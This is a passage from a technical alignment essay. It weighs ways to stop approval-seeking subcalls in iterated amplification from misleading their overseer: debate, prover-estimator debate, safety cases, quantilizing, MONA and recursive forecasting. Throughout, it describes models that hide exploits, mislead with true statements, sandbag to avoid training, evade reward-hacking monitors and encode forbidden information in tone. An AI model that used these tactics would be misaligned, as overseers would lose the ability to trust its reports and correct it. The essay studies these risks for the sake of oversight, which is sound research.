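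According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning, reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They also demonstrated it with an open-weight Qwen model, and other researchers with a Gemma model. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers might avoid the effect by training the whole model. It is harder to say what happens with the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

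If an approval-seeking tendency passed between models in the same way, developers could delete every report that mentions the framework, train the next model on accurate reports about other modules, and still get a model that writes to win the overseer's approval. This is speculative, because approval-seeking may not pass through unrelated data. It is a way of choosing answers, while a liking for cats is a simple trait that researchers switched on with a prompt. But the experiments weaken the assumption that a copy can inherit only what is visible in the answers it was trained on.

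Under reinforcement learning, a learned exploit can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues review evidence that a model trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It may then apply the strategy of satisfying the evaluator in new situations. They say this can escalate into deceiving people, hiding its intentions and pretending to comply with training, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

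Each round of amplification gives the model new questions and an overseer with new helpers, so it matters whether the model has learned one exploit or a general way to find them. If it has learned only one false sentence about error objects, H can remove the exploit by learning that the sentence is false. But a model that has learned to work out what H fails to check will look for another exploit. Tracking the frequency of a single exploit would then be misleading, because each one may be rare or short-lived while the total keeps rising.

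The strategy spreads further in some cases than in others. Anthropic's "Hacker Opus" behaved normally on alignment tests unrelated to grading, but that is only slightly reassuring for a question tree, where every answer might go to a grader. The strategy may spread only a little to other kinds of misbehaviour, but it is quite likely to spread from one subquestion to another.

### What a direct test would need

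None of these experiments tested approval-hacking across full rounds of amplification, and there may be no published test that does. The 2018 experiments used full rounds but didn't use approval. Wolf and colleagues trained on approval repeatedly, but without subquestions or helpers. The book-summarizing work came closest because it used approval training in a real tree, but Wu and colleagues didn't track whether a particular exploit became more common from one round to the next.

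With fairly modest resources, researchers could directly test whether distillation amplifies approval-hacking. They would need questions with known answers that the overseer can't see, an overseer that gets help from the latest model, and a planted exploit with a known starting frequency. Some runs would distil by copying and others by maximizing approval, and half of the runs would include a restart. The most informative measurement would be the exploit's advantage in approval after each round. If better helpers push this advantage below zero, reinforcement learning will remove the exploit faster than copying could. If the advantage grows because the helpers have learned the exploit too, a penalty that was strong enough in the first round may fail in the second.

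## Whether rewarding rival answerers restores the guarantee

Developers could try to keep an exploit from earning reward by rewarding another copy of the model for exposing it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, works this way. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and developers reward whichever one the judge favours.

The argument that HCH is safe assumes that the person at every node tries to answer correctly, and an approval-seeking subcall breaks that assumption. Safety arguments for debate instead assume that players try only to win, and are meant to show that telling the truth is their best strategy. An approval-seeking model fits that assumption. If debate works, developers can use subcalls that don't aim to be right, as long as they make sure that the right answer wins.

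### Debating the payment report

Suppose the payment subcall's score depends on a debate. One copy of the model, the answerer, defends the claim that the payment module writes no user data to the log. Another copy, the challenger, gains whatever the answerer loses. The challenger says the ninth logging statement can write a card number. The answerer replies that it writes only an error object. The challenger says the object's "context" field holds the customer's request, and H settles the dispute by opening one file.

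With ordinary helpers, H missed this leak because nobody asked what the error object could contain. In a debate, the challenger has a reason to bring up the leak. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a similar exchange about a large code change. The dispute narrows to which version of a library is running in production, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

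A debate follows only one path through the question tree, but good players anticipate where each path leads. An answerer that expects the challenger to find the weakest branch has a reason not to leave any branch weak. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. The proof assumes that both players have unlimited computing power.

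Because the players only want to win, a small mistake in the scoring rule can reward dishonesty. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, gives an example. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest player says 98% and the dishonest player says 99.99%. If the player who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest player wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score fixes this. The dishonest player then scores about 0.02 more than the honest player when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, so honesty scores higher on average.

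They found a similar fix for players who mislead using only true statements, as the helper did when it told H that the ninth statement names no user fields. The opponent can make the debate about whether the statements support the answer.

### A flaw that neither player can find

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a player splits a false claim into many plausible parts. Both players know that at least one part is wrong, but neither can find it.

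Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest player can still claim that it has none, and split this claim into "there is no factor below X" and "there is no factor above X". The honest player knows that one of these is false, but working out which would be a step towards factoring it.

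The same thing could happen with a program in which exactly one of 1,000 small pieces leaks user data. Both copies are sure that the program leaks, because it resembles thousands of leaky programs they saw in training. Finding the leak would mean tracing all 1,000 pieces, which is more work than a debate allows. The answerer claims that the program doesn't leak and splits this into ten claims, each covering 100 pieces. The challenger picks one, and the answerer splits it into ten claims covering ten pieces each. The next split produces claims about single pieces.

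The challenger can only guess at each split, so the chance of reaching the leak is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

The answerer therefore wins 999 debates out of 1,000 with a claim both players know is false. An honest answerer whose program had no leak would win all 1,000, so training has to distinguish the two by a single debate in 1,000. H can hardly tell the two cases apart, because almost every piece H opens is clean in both.

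H could reject long arguments whose flaws would be hard to find, but H would then reject many true ones too. A dishonest challenger can always say that there must be a flaw somewhere but that it doesn't know where. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for some physics questions and found that these were long and fragile too. Two had around 30 statements when less than half of the tree was filled in. To side with the honest player, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

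They thought this might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. A parent call that receives ten plausible subanswers is in the same position as H and may not even have a challenger. Obfuscated arguments can also arise without anyone asking for them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this happened in the human debates.

The theoretical guarantee therefore covers fewer answers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players have realistic computing power, developers can trust only answers in a class called MA. Roughly, these are answers whose whole proof a player could write out for an efficient checker that can make random choices, and developers who can check the whole proof don't need a debate.

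### Asking the rival for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only says how likely each part is to be true. The answerer becomes a prover, which has to find a mistake in those probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
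2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for H to judge.

In each round the prover earns, apart from a weighting,

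direction × (outcome − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. The direction is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high and 0 if it called p about right. In the last round, the outcome is H's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the outcome comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, so those rounds test whether the estimator is consistent. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate.

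The estimator has the information that the 1,000-piece program contains a leak, so it assigns "no leak" a probability of 0. After the first split, it treats exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It therefore assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, which is consistent with the first estimate. The probability for each subclaim rises to 99% after the next split and 99.9% for single pieces.

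When H opens the last piece, the prover can claim that 99.9% is too low. It then gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, which averages to zero. Claiming that 99.9% is too high also averages zero, so the lie that won nearly every ordinary debate now gains nothing on average.

### What the theorem promises

The protocol also has to reward an honest prover, which requires an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most e, the parent's answer is wrong with probability at most ρe.

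Their example is a review of drug trials in which two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works. The majority is lost if a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so a 25% error rate spread evenly over them can flip the conclusion, which gives ρ = 4. The claim "none of these ten modules leaks" is more fragile, because one error makes it false. If the errors never coincide, ten subanswers that are each wrong 1% of the time make the parent wrong 10% of the time, so ρ = 10.

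Let d be the number of levels of splitting. The theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are ρ-stable.
- For any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power holds the prover's average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

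Lying therefore lowers the prover's reward once the estimator has learned to reply well. If the prover chooses a strategy that does best against the estimator's best reply, it answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, or more than 95% for ε = 1%. This requires the conditions to fail on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, which is about one in 25,600 for ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting.

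Stability also determines how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. The number grows roughly as ρᵈ, compared with qᵈ for ordinary debate in which the challenger guesses. With three levels of ten-way splitting, a stable argument with ρ = 4 takes about 64 debates, while ordinary debate takes 1,000. But if the prover defends "the program does not leak" by arguing that none of the modules leaks, ρ is also 10, and the advantage disappears.

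A prover might do better with several independent kinds of evidence. It could search the logs after running the program with test card numbers, scan the code automatically, and have another copy review the riskiest modules. The conclusion could then survive one faulty piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that a prover defending a code change should supply enough tests to make its case even if the estimator doubts each one. If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose. They describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because the estimator can still defeat false answers.

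The theorem proves that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would need to know the correct answers. Developers can't run that procedure, so they have to rely on training to find an estimator. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q) for q-way splits, which is 64 for two-way splits and about a billion for ten-way splits. The guarantee covers average performance over a set of questions, not each answer.

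In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post introducing *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said she was impressed by the theory but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscation. She pointed out that developers could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. She was commenting on the first version of the protocol, whose main theorem contained an error that the July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability. Her objection still seems right for module-by-module arguments.

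Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. Developers could let the estimator read the prover's thoughts or context, and make the two models similar. This is informed oversight again, except that the estimator rather than H must have the overseer's knowledge. That should be easier for a copy of the prover than for a person, though a copy also shares the prover's blind spots.

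### Questions the judge gets wrong

A challenger exposes a flaw only if it is rewarded for doing so. Suppose H wrongly believes that the program's framework strips user data from error objects. A challenger who says otherwise will lose unless it can change H's mind, so an approval-seeking challenger will criticize something else. The answerer also has a reason to steer the debate towards error objects.

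Players can make a judge's rare mistakes common because they choose which questions reach the judge. Suppose H, as judge, would get only one in 1,000 ordinary questions about code wrong. If training teaches the players to steer half of all debates to questions H gets wrong, H will decide half of all debates wrongly. Developers would therefore have to test H on the questions that trained players ask.

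The UK AI Security Institute has worked on debate rules that would tolerate such errors. Under one idea, developers assume that H is wrong on at most a small share of questions, without knowing which. The challenger may overturn H's answers on up to that share. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the answerer can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. To enforce the limit, developers save a copy of the challenger from the start of the debate and let it decide which answers to overturn. They can then test that copy on sample questions to see whether it overturns too many.

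Measuring the limit over all possible questions about code could make honest answers impossible to defend. The 1,000 questions about one program are a tiny share of that total, so a challenger could overturn the answers to all of them without exceeding the limit. Measuring the limit over the questions that trained players ask would help, but those questions change as the players learn. Developers might have to set the limit by trial and error, raising it until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

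A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post described a bias that helps the prover more directly. If people underrate any claim that sounds negative, the prover can word the subclaims it writes so that H's judgements contradict one another. The estimator then loses points either for disagreeing with H or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this kind of bias is a big issue. Such a bias can make the answer unsafe even if H judges every branch of the argument, so improving how the players choose a branch would not be enough.

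### Tests of debate

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge questions it. H is in a similar position when it scores the payment report with no rival. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several such experiments with human and model judges. Judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

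Newer results suggest that the judge has to be reasonably capable for debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as in a pairing with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) took account of what judges believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer didn't count as a success for debate. People revised mistaken judgements after a debate, but weaker models did not. Judges who were less confident at the start benefited more.

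These results are a warning for amplification, where a model often stands in for H. A weak model may save human time but learn nothing from the challenger.

The form of the debate also matters. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debate without a fixed structure. Barnes and Christiano had moved away from that format because dishonest players could be vague, deliberately misread their opponent or draw attention away from their weakest points.

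In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests whose passages can be several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the place of H and judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

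In each training iteration, the models debated each question three times. Guan and Hou trained the estimator every iteration to match the stronger models' verdicts, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with the prover's reward staying near zero.

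| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou looked at | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Squared error of its estimates | Large swings and no consistent improvement |
| Splits are stable | Whether subclaims fit the claim above them | Subclaims drifted off the point |
| Each player replies well to the other | The prover's reward and how much it changed | Reward near zero or negative, and almost no change |
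| Final verdicts are reliable | Agreement between repeated verdicts | Noisy rewards, weakly related to correctness |

In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim was barely related to the one before it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, because good incentives don't guarantee that training will find the behaviour they favour. The general point is right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover received only 20 updates in 100 iterations, so it isn't surprising that it barely changed. The estimator failed even though it trained on verdicts from stronger models, which suggests it wasn't capable enough for the task. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation. They say that the results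 don't refute the theory. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, so a proper test would need much more computing power.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what developers would have to show if they relied on debate. The researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four claims:

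- Training has taught the model to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
- A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- Further debate training during deployment keeps that share small.
- So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up strategies that would score much better. A schemer might deliberately avoid a good counterargument, for instance, so that training never reinforces it. Developers might check for this by training another model to predict how much more reward the original model could find, or by taking the best of many answers from a trusted model to see what score is possible.

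The safety case doesn't require a direct search for scheming, which Buhl and colleagues consider hard to define. If the reward can mostly be trusted, developers only have to show that the model earns nearly as much reward as it could. Such a model answers correctly most of the time, whatever its motive. The researchers admit that nobody yet knows how to get a robust exploration guarantee, and call this a major gap.

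An approval-seeking model fits this part of the argument better than a schemer does, because it has no reason to hold back a winning strategy. Training can still get stuck at a poor level of play, as it may have for Guan and Hou. But if the only worry is approval-seeking, the argument depends mostly on the second claim, that winning answers tend to be right.

To support that claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a computation they call M, which would generate every possible argument and counterargument and run a simulated human judge on every path. M would take too much computation to run, so a debate is meant to reach the same answer by following one path. The developers would have to show that M gives the right answer and that debate matches M despite obfuscated arguments. For the second requirement, the researchers rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption.

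Like HCH, M builds an answer to a hard question out of a vast number of small human judgements, so debate still relies on sound judges even though it removes the need for honest answerers. M can also give a wrong answer when every judge is right. In one branch, a player might define "user data" to exclude card numbers and truthfully say that a module logs no user data. In another, it might use the ordinary meaning of the term to conclude that customers' cards are safe. No judge sees both branches, so none can notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the player about its earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

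The last two claims are about limiting the harm from the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that those errors could be as harmful as the model can make them, and ask how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten in a run of 1,000 actions, and the model errs once per run on average. If the errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in ten million. But a model that concentrated its errors could make ten in one of every ten runs at the same average rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent such coordination, though the researchers note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

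An approval-seeking model's errors will also cluster, even though it has no plan to sabotage the research, because it repeats a mistake wherever the judges reward it. If the judges wrongly trust a certain kind of experiment, a paper could rely on that kind of experiment at every step. The safety case includes an extra check in which a version of the model debates the finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Like voting, this check does little to catch a mistake that the judges share.

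Correct answers may not be enough for safety either. Buhl and colleagues note that a paper could contain only true statements and still mislead its readers in ways that a debate about its accuracy would miss. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that players who are honest and follow the rules can still reveal information they shouldn't through what they say.

Buhl and colleagues don't think developers could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to get, though they are tentatively optimistic that better tools, better-chosen judges and rules that block certain kinds of claim could improve that input.

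## Limiting how hard and how far each subcall optimizes

Debate lets both copies search as hard as they can for a winning argument and relies on the rules to make the true answer win. Developers could instead limit how much each subcall searches for high-scoring answers, or keep its answer from affecting later rewards. Every such limit reduces capability to some degree, and none makes H better at recognizing a false report.

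### Imitating wherever nobody needs to search

Saunders argued that imitation and approval training can lead to the same result, but he would still use imitation wherever possible. If people can split a problem into steps and solve it without searching, he thinks copying them is more likely to be safe by default than approval training or debate. Developers would use approval training only for the remaining questions.

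In the data-leak example, the model can learn most of the work by imitation. People can show it how to find logging statements, trace what goes into each one, and combine ten module reports. Approval training can work for finding inputs that make the program leak data, since H can test each input.

Deciding how to split the question is the hard case. If people forget that crash reports can carry data out of a program, a model that copies them will miss this too. Saunders didn't know how imitation alone could find better ways of splitting questions than people already use. Developers could instead search for the splits that overseers approve of most, but this would put an approval-seeker in the top call. It could learn to choose ten subquestions with reassuring answers. Scoring each split by how many planted leaks it uncovers could reduce this risk.

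Saunders worried that many problems would need approval-maximizing search somewhere. The rule still helps developers know where to look for exploits. If only five of the 111 calls are trained on approval, overseers can focus all their auditing on those five, though any one of them can still mislead the top call.

### Restricting what a subcall may say

Developers could also run automatic checks that discard any answer outside a class they consider safe. Saunders gives the example of a debate in which every move must be either a sentence from a library that people wrote in advance or a single direct quotation from a human-written text.

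Suppose the payment subcall may answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure", followed by one quoted line of code. If the module has 3,000 lines, the subcall has 9,000 possible answers, and none of them is the false claim that the framework strips user data. But the subcall can still answer "no" and quote the ninth logging statement, which names no user fields. H has already seen that line and found it reassuring. The restriction therefore removes persuasive prose, but a subcall can still mislead H by choosing which true facts to show.

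It also rules out some honest answers. The card number passes through several files on its way to the log, and no single line shows the whole route. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *MONA* with restricting what AI agents may do. A fixed set of safe actions can work for managing a data centre's workload, where people know which actions are risky, but in most real settings there are too many ways to reach a given result.

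Saunders also hoped that a sceptical judge could quickly reject anything they don't understand, and that a model imitating the judge would reject anything unlike its training data. He hadn't worked this out in detail and said it might fail in some obvious way. This approach should help against strange inputs that make a reader behave unpredictably, but it would do little about the clean report, because that report is easy to understand and looks like hundreds of accurate ones.

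A model trained against a filter can also learn what gets past it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding tasks that it could cheat on, while monitors checked for cheating. Monitors that had more influence on the reward suppressed cheating better, but the model also learned to evade them more often. Simulated monitors with only 70% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit.

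### Taking a good answer instead of the best one

Quantilizing, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the search without restricting the form of the answer. Developers sample answers from a model that has not been trained for approval, rank them by approval, keep a fixed top fraction, and pick one of those at random.

If exploits make up a share e of ordinary answers and developers keep the top share q, then

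chance of picking an exploit ≤ e/q.

Keeping only the top 1% of answers makes any remaining answer at most 100 times as likely. If 1 in 10,000 answers is an exploit, the risk is therefore at most 1% per call. The risk reaches that limit when the exploit outscores every honest answer, because it is then always kept. Taking the best of 10,000 answers would select such an exploit 63% of the time. The 1% limit holds however highly the exploit scores, whereas the effect of a penalty like β depends on the exploit's advantage in approval, which developers don't know.

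A 1% risk of error per call makes at least one error much more likely when 111 calls contribute to one answer. The table assumes that the exploit outscores every honest answer and that the calls err independently.

| Share of ordinary answers kept | Risk per call | Chance of at least one exploit in 111 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 67% |
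| 0.1% | 10% | over 99.99% |

At the 1% setting, developers should expect about one exploit per tree. Only about 3% of trees would hide a single leak, as with random failures at the same rate. Adjusting q can't bring the chance of any exploit below 1%, because 111 unselected answers already carry a 1.1% risk. Developers who want a lower chance would first have to make exploits rarer in unselected answers.

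The calculation also requires e to be accurate for each question, not just on average. Suppose exploits occur only on questions about error objects, which are 1 in 100 questions, and 1% of the ordinary answers to those questions are exploits. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the top 1% of answers to those questions may all be exploits, so quantilizing gives no protection there.

Repeated distillation can remove the protection as well. If developers train the next model to copy the selected answers, its exploit rate may be 1%. If they then use that model's answers as the new baseline and again keep the top 1%, every answer they keep could be an exploit. They can prevent this by always drawing from the original model's answers, but the system then improves much less each round.

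Farquhar and colleagues object that the right share or set of ordinary answers is hard to choose. Approval training makes the choice harder, because a safe value of q depends on how common exploits are, including those nobody has found.

Christiano thought that quantilizing around an attempted imitation might help, but this doesn't address his objection that competitive systems will keep searching for high-scoring actions after training. Amplification also strengthens whatever optimizing its human participants already do.

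Wei Dai replied that an overseer can tailor each search to its purpose. H could try 100,000 inputs when looking for a leak but consider only a few drafts of an explanation of why the program is safe. A quantilizer built into training would sample from the same top fraction of options in both cases. But Dai's reply assumes H can tell which searches are dangerous, and H may be asking approval-seeking helpers for advice on that too.

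### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Quantilizing limits how hard a subcall optimizes. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", limits how far ahead it does so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, remove this credit and choose each action to maximize

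rₜ + Aₜ.

Here rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what follows. The model can still learn long plans, but only where the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

The basic form of approval-based amplification is already close to MONA, since each answer gets its own score. MONA makes more difference when a subcall takes several steps. Suppose H asks the payment subcall to write a checklist for reviewing the module and then to write the report. The subcall could write a checklist with only two items, which are to count the logging statements and to confirm that none of them names a user field. This checklist looks reasonable, but it makes the false report easy to pass. Ordinary training would reinforce the weak checklist when the report scored well. Under MONA, the checklist's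 score depends only on what H thinks of it at the time, so the subcall has no incentive to weaken it to help the report score well.

The first of the paper's three experiments closely resembles this example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as checking only that an empty list gives zero, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained with MONA on the same scores, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

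In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh teacher, and the monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

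The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes to collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

These results show that a model can learn to coordinate its steps against an overseer, and that removing credit for later rewards can stop it even if the overseer never notices the trick. But they depend partly on the grader. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a grader that checked only correctness would have scored trivial tests about as highly as thorough ones. He thinks the actual grader also rewarded thoroughness. If H sees nothing wrong with the weak checklist, MONA removes the extra incentive to write it but adds no incentive to write a better one.

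### When foresight depends on what happens next

MONA stopped working in the loan task when the researchers no longer asked a grader to assess the rewritten application. They instead gave the application to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Developers would recreate this problem in a question tree if they passed the payment report to the log-files call and scored the report by how well the resulting conclusion scored. Even if they froze the log-files call, the payment subcall could still learn what to write to influence it.

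Consulting a better forecaster can also reintroduce the problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan task. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and push the price up. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick. An amplified overseer could make the same mistake by asking helpers, "Will this report hold up?" A helper that predicts scores well may say yes because it predicts that nobody will open the right file. H would do better to ask how the report establishes that line 9 is safe.

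Filan suggested that an overseer is dangerous when they can foresee that a trick will earn a high reward but not how it will do so. An overseer who can't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the trick's first step, and one who understands the trick will reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely in someone thinking a plan through, but agreed it could happen with a prediction market. It seems more likely in amplification, because helpers may improve H's forecasts much faster than they improve H's understanding.

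They also discussed Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that when an overseer imagines where an action will lead, the imagined result can be deceptive too. For example, someone reading the first paragraph of a book might picture the finished book and approve, without realizing that it would be propaganda. Lindner accepted that the policy with the highest approval could exploit this, but argued that training is unlikely to find such a policy, because its early steps will usually look odd to the overseer and won't earn extra approval.

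### Why one persuasive answer gets through

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a diagram of causes and rewards, MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the current approval, so a subcall can gain by making H think that its answer will be useful.

The clean report on the payment module takes only one step, so if the sentence about the framework makes H score this report higher, MONA reinforces it just as ordinary approval training does. MONA would stop the subcall from adding the sentence solely to make a later report easier to pass. The subcall could still add it to raise this report's score, and later reports would be easier to pass as a result.

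The programming task had its own one-step trick, writing code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long code. They argue that one-step tricks are usually easier to detect and prevent, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Splitting questions makes the steps smaller, but H still gets the payment report wrong, even though it is short. H would need an even smaller step, such as a claim about where one value comes from.

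The paper offers no full guarantee, even for tricks with several steps. A model might take the first step because it looks good in its own right, and later find that it can finish the trick. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks. Their view is reasonable, since the model would have to come across the opportunity by chance.

The drawback is that a model can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. The researchers point to AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players initially thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. Still, MONA can make a model more capable than imitation can. The paper proves that the MONA policy gets at least as much reward as an expert if the overseer's approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do from that point on. Lindner expects larger gains in practice, because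 he can recognize good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

The proof assumes that the approval is accurate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing exact approval in the grid task with approval learned from examples. The first two rows of the table come from the original team's released data.

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
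|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the cheating back. The learned approval also came from two classifiers, one of which had learned to recognize the camera trick. A real overseer would lack that help, and MONA is attractive mainly because nobody needs to know what the trick is.

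### Rewarding a prediction of the next judgement

A model that cares only about near-term scores has little reason to work hard on a question whose answer will arrive long after its reward. In April 2026, Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposed a way around this, based mostly on ideas from Mallen. Instead of asking in August who will win an election in November, developers build a chain:

1. In August, the model predicts what it will forecast in September.
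2. In September, it predicts what it will forecast in October, and developers score the August answer against this one.
3. In October, it predicts the winner, and developers score the September answer.
4. In November, they score the October answer against the result.

Each reward arrives within a month, but the last one depends on the facts. If the model can predict a mistake it would make in October, the October copy has a reason to avoid it. So the best strategy at every link should be to forecast the actual result.

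How well the chain resists a corrupted copy depends on where that copy is and whether earlier copies can predict the corruption. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a candidate wins, but the October copy always answers 25 points too high, so it says 65%. The September copy scores highest by matching that answer, and the August copy scores highest by matching September's, so the error passes back through the whole chain and both copies get full marks for a bad forecast. If the fault instead occurs unpredictably, one time in ten, and developers score by squared error, the earlier copies' best answer is the average, 42.5%, which is only 2.5 points too high.

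The election result then corrects the October copy, whose squared error is larger by an average of 0.25², or 0.0625. Once training has fixed the October copy, the September copy has a better target to match, and then so does the August copy. A fault in the August copy does less harm, because no other copy is trained to match it and the September answer exposes the fault within a month. But if someone falsifies the recorded result, no later link can correct the chain. Arun accepts that without the facts at the end, the copies could predict anything as long as they agreed with one another.

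A bias that all copies share can also build up. If each copy adds five percentage points to its prediction of the next copy's answer, 40% becomes 55% after three links. Training should reduce this, because every link produces a visible error.

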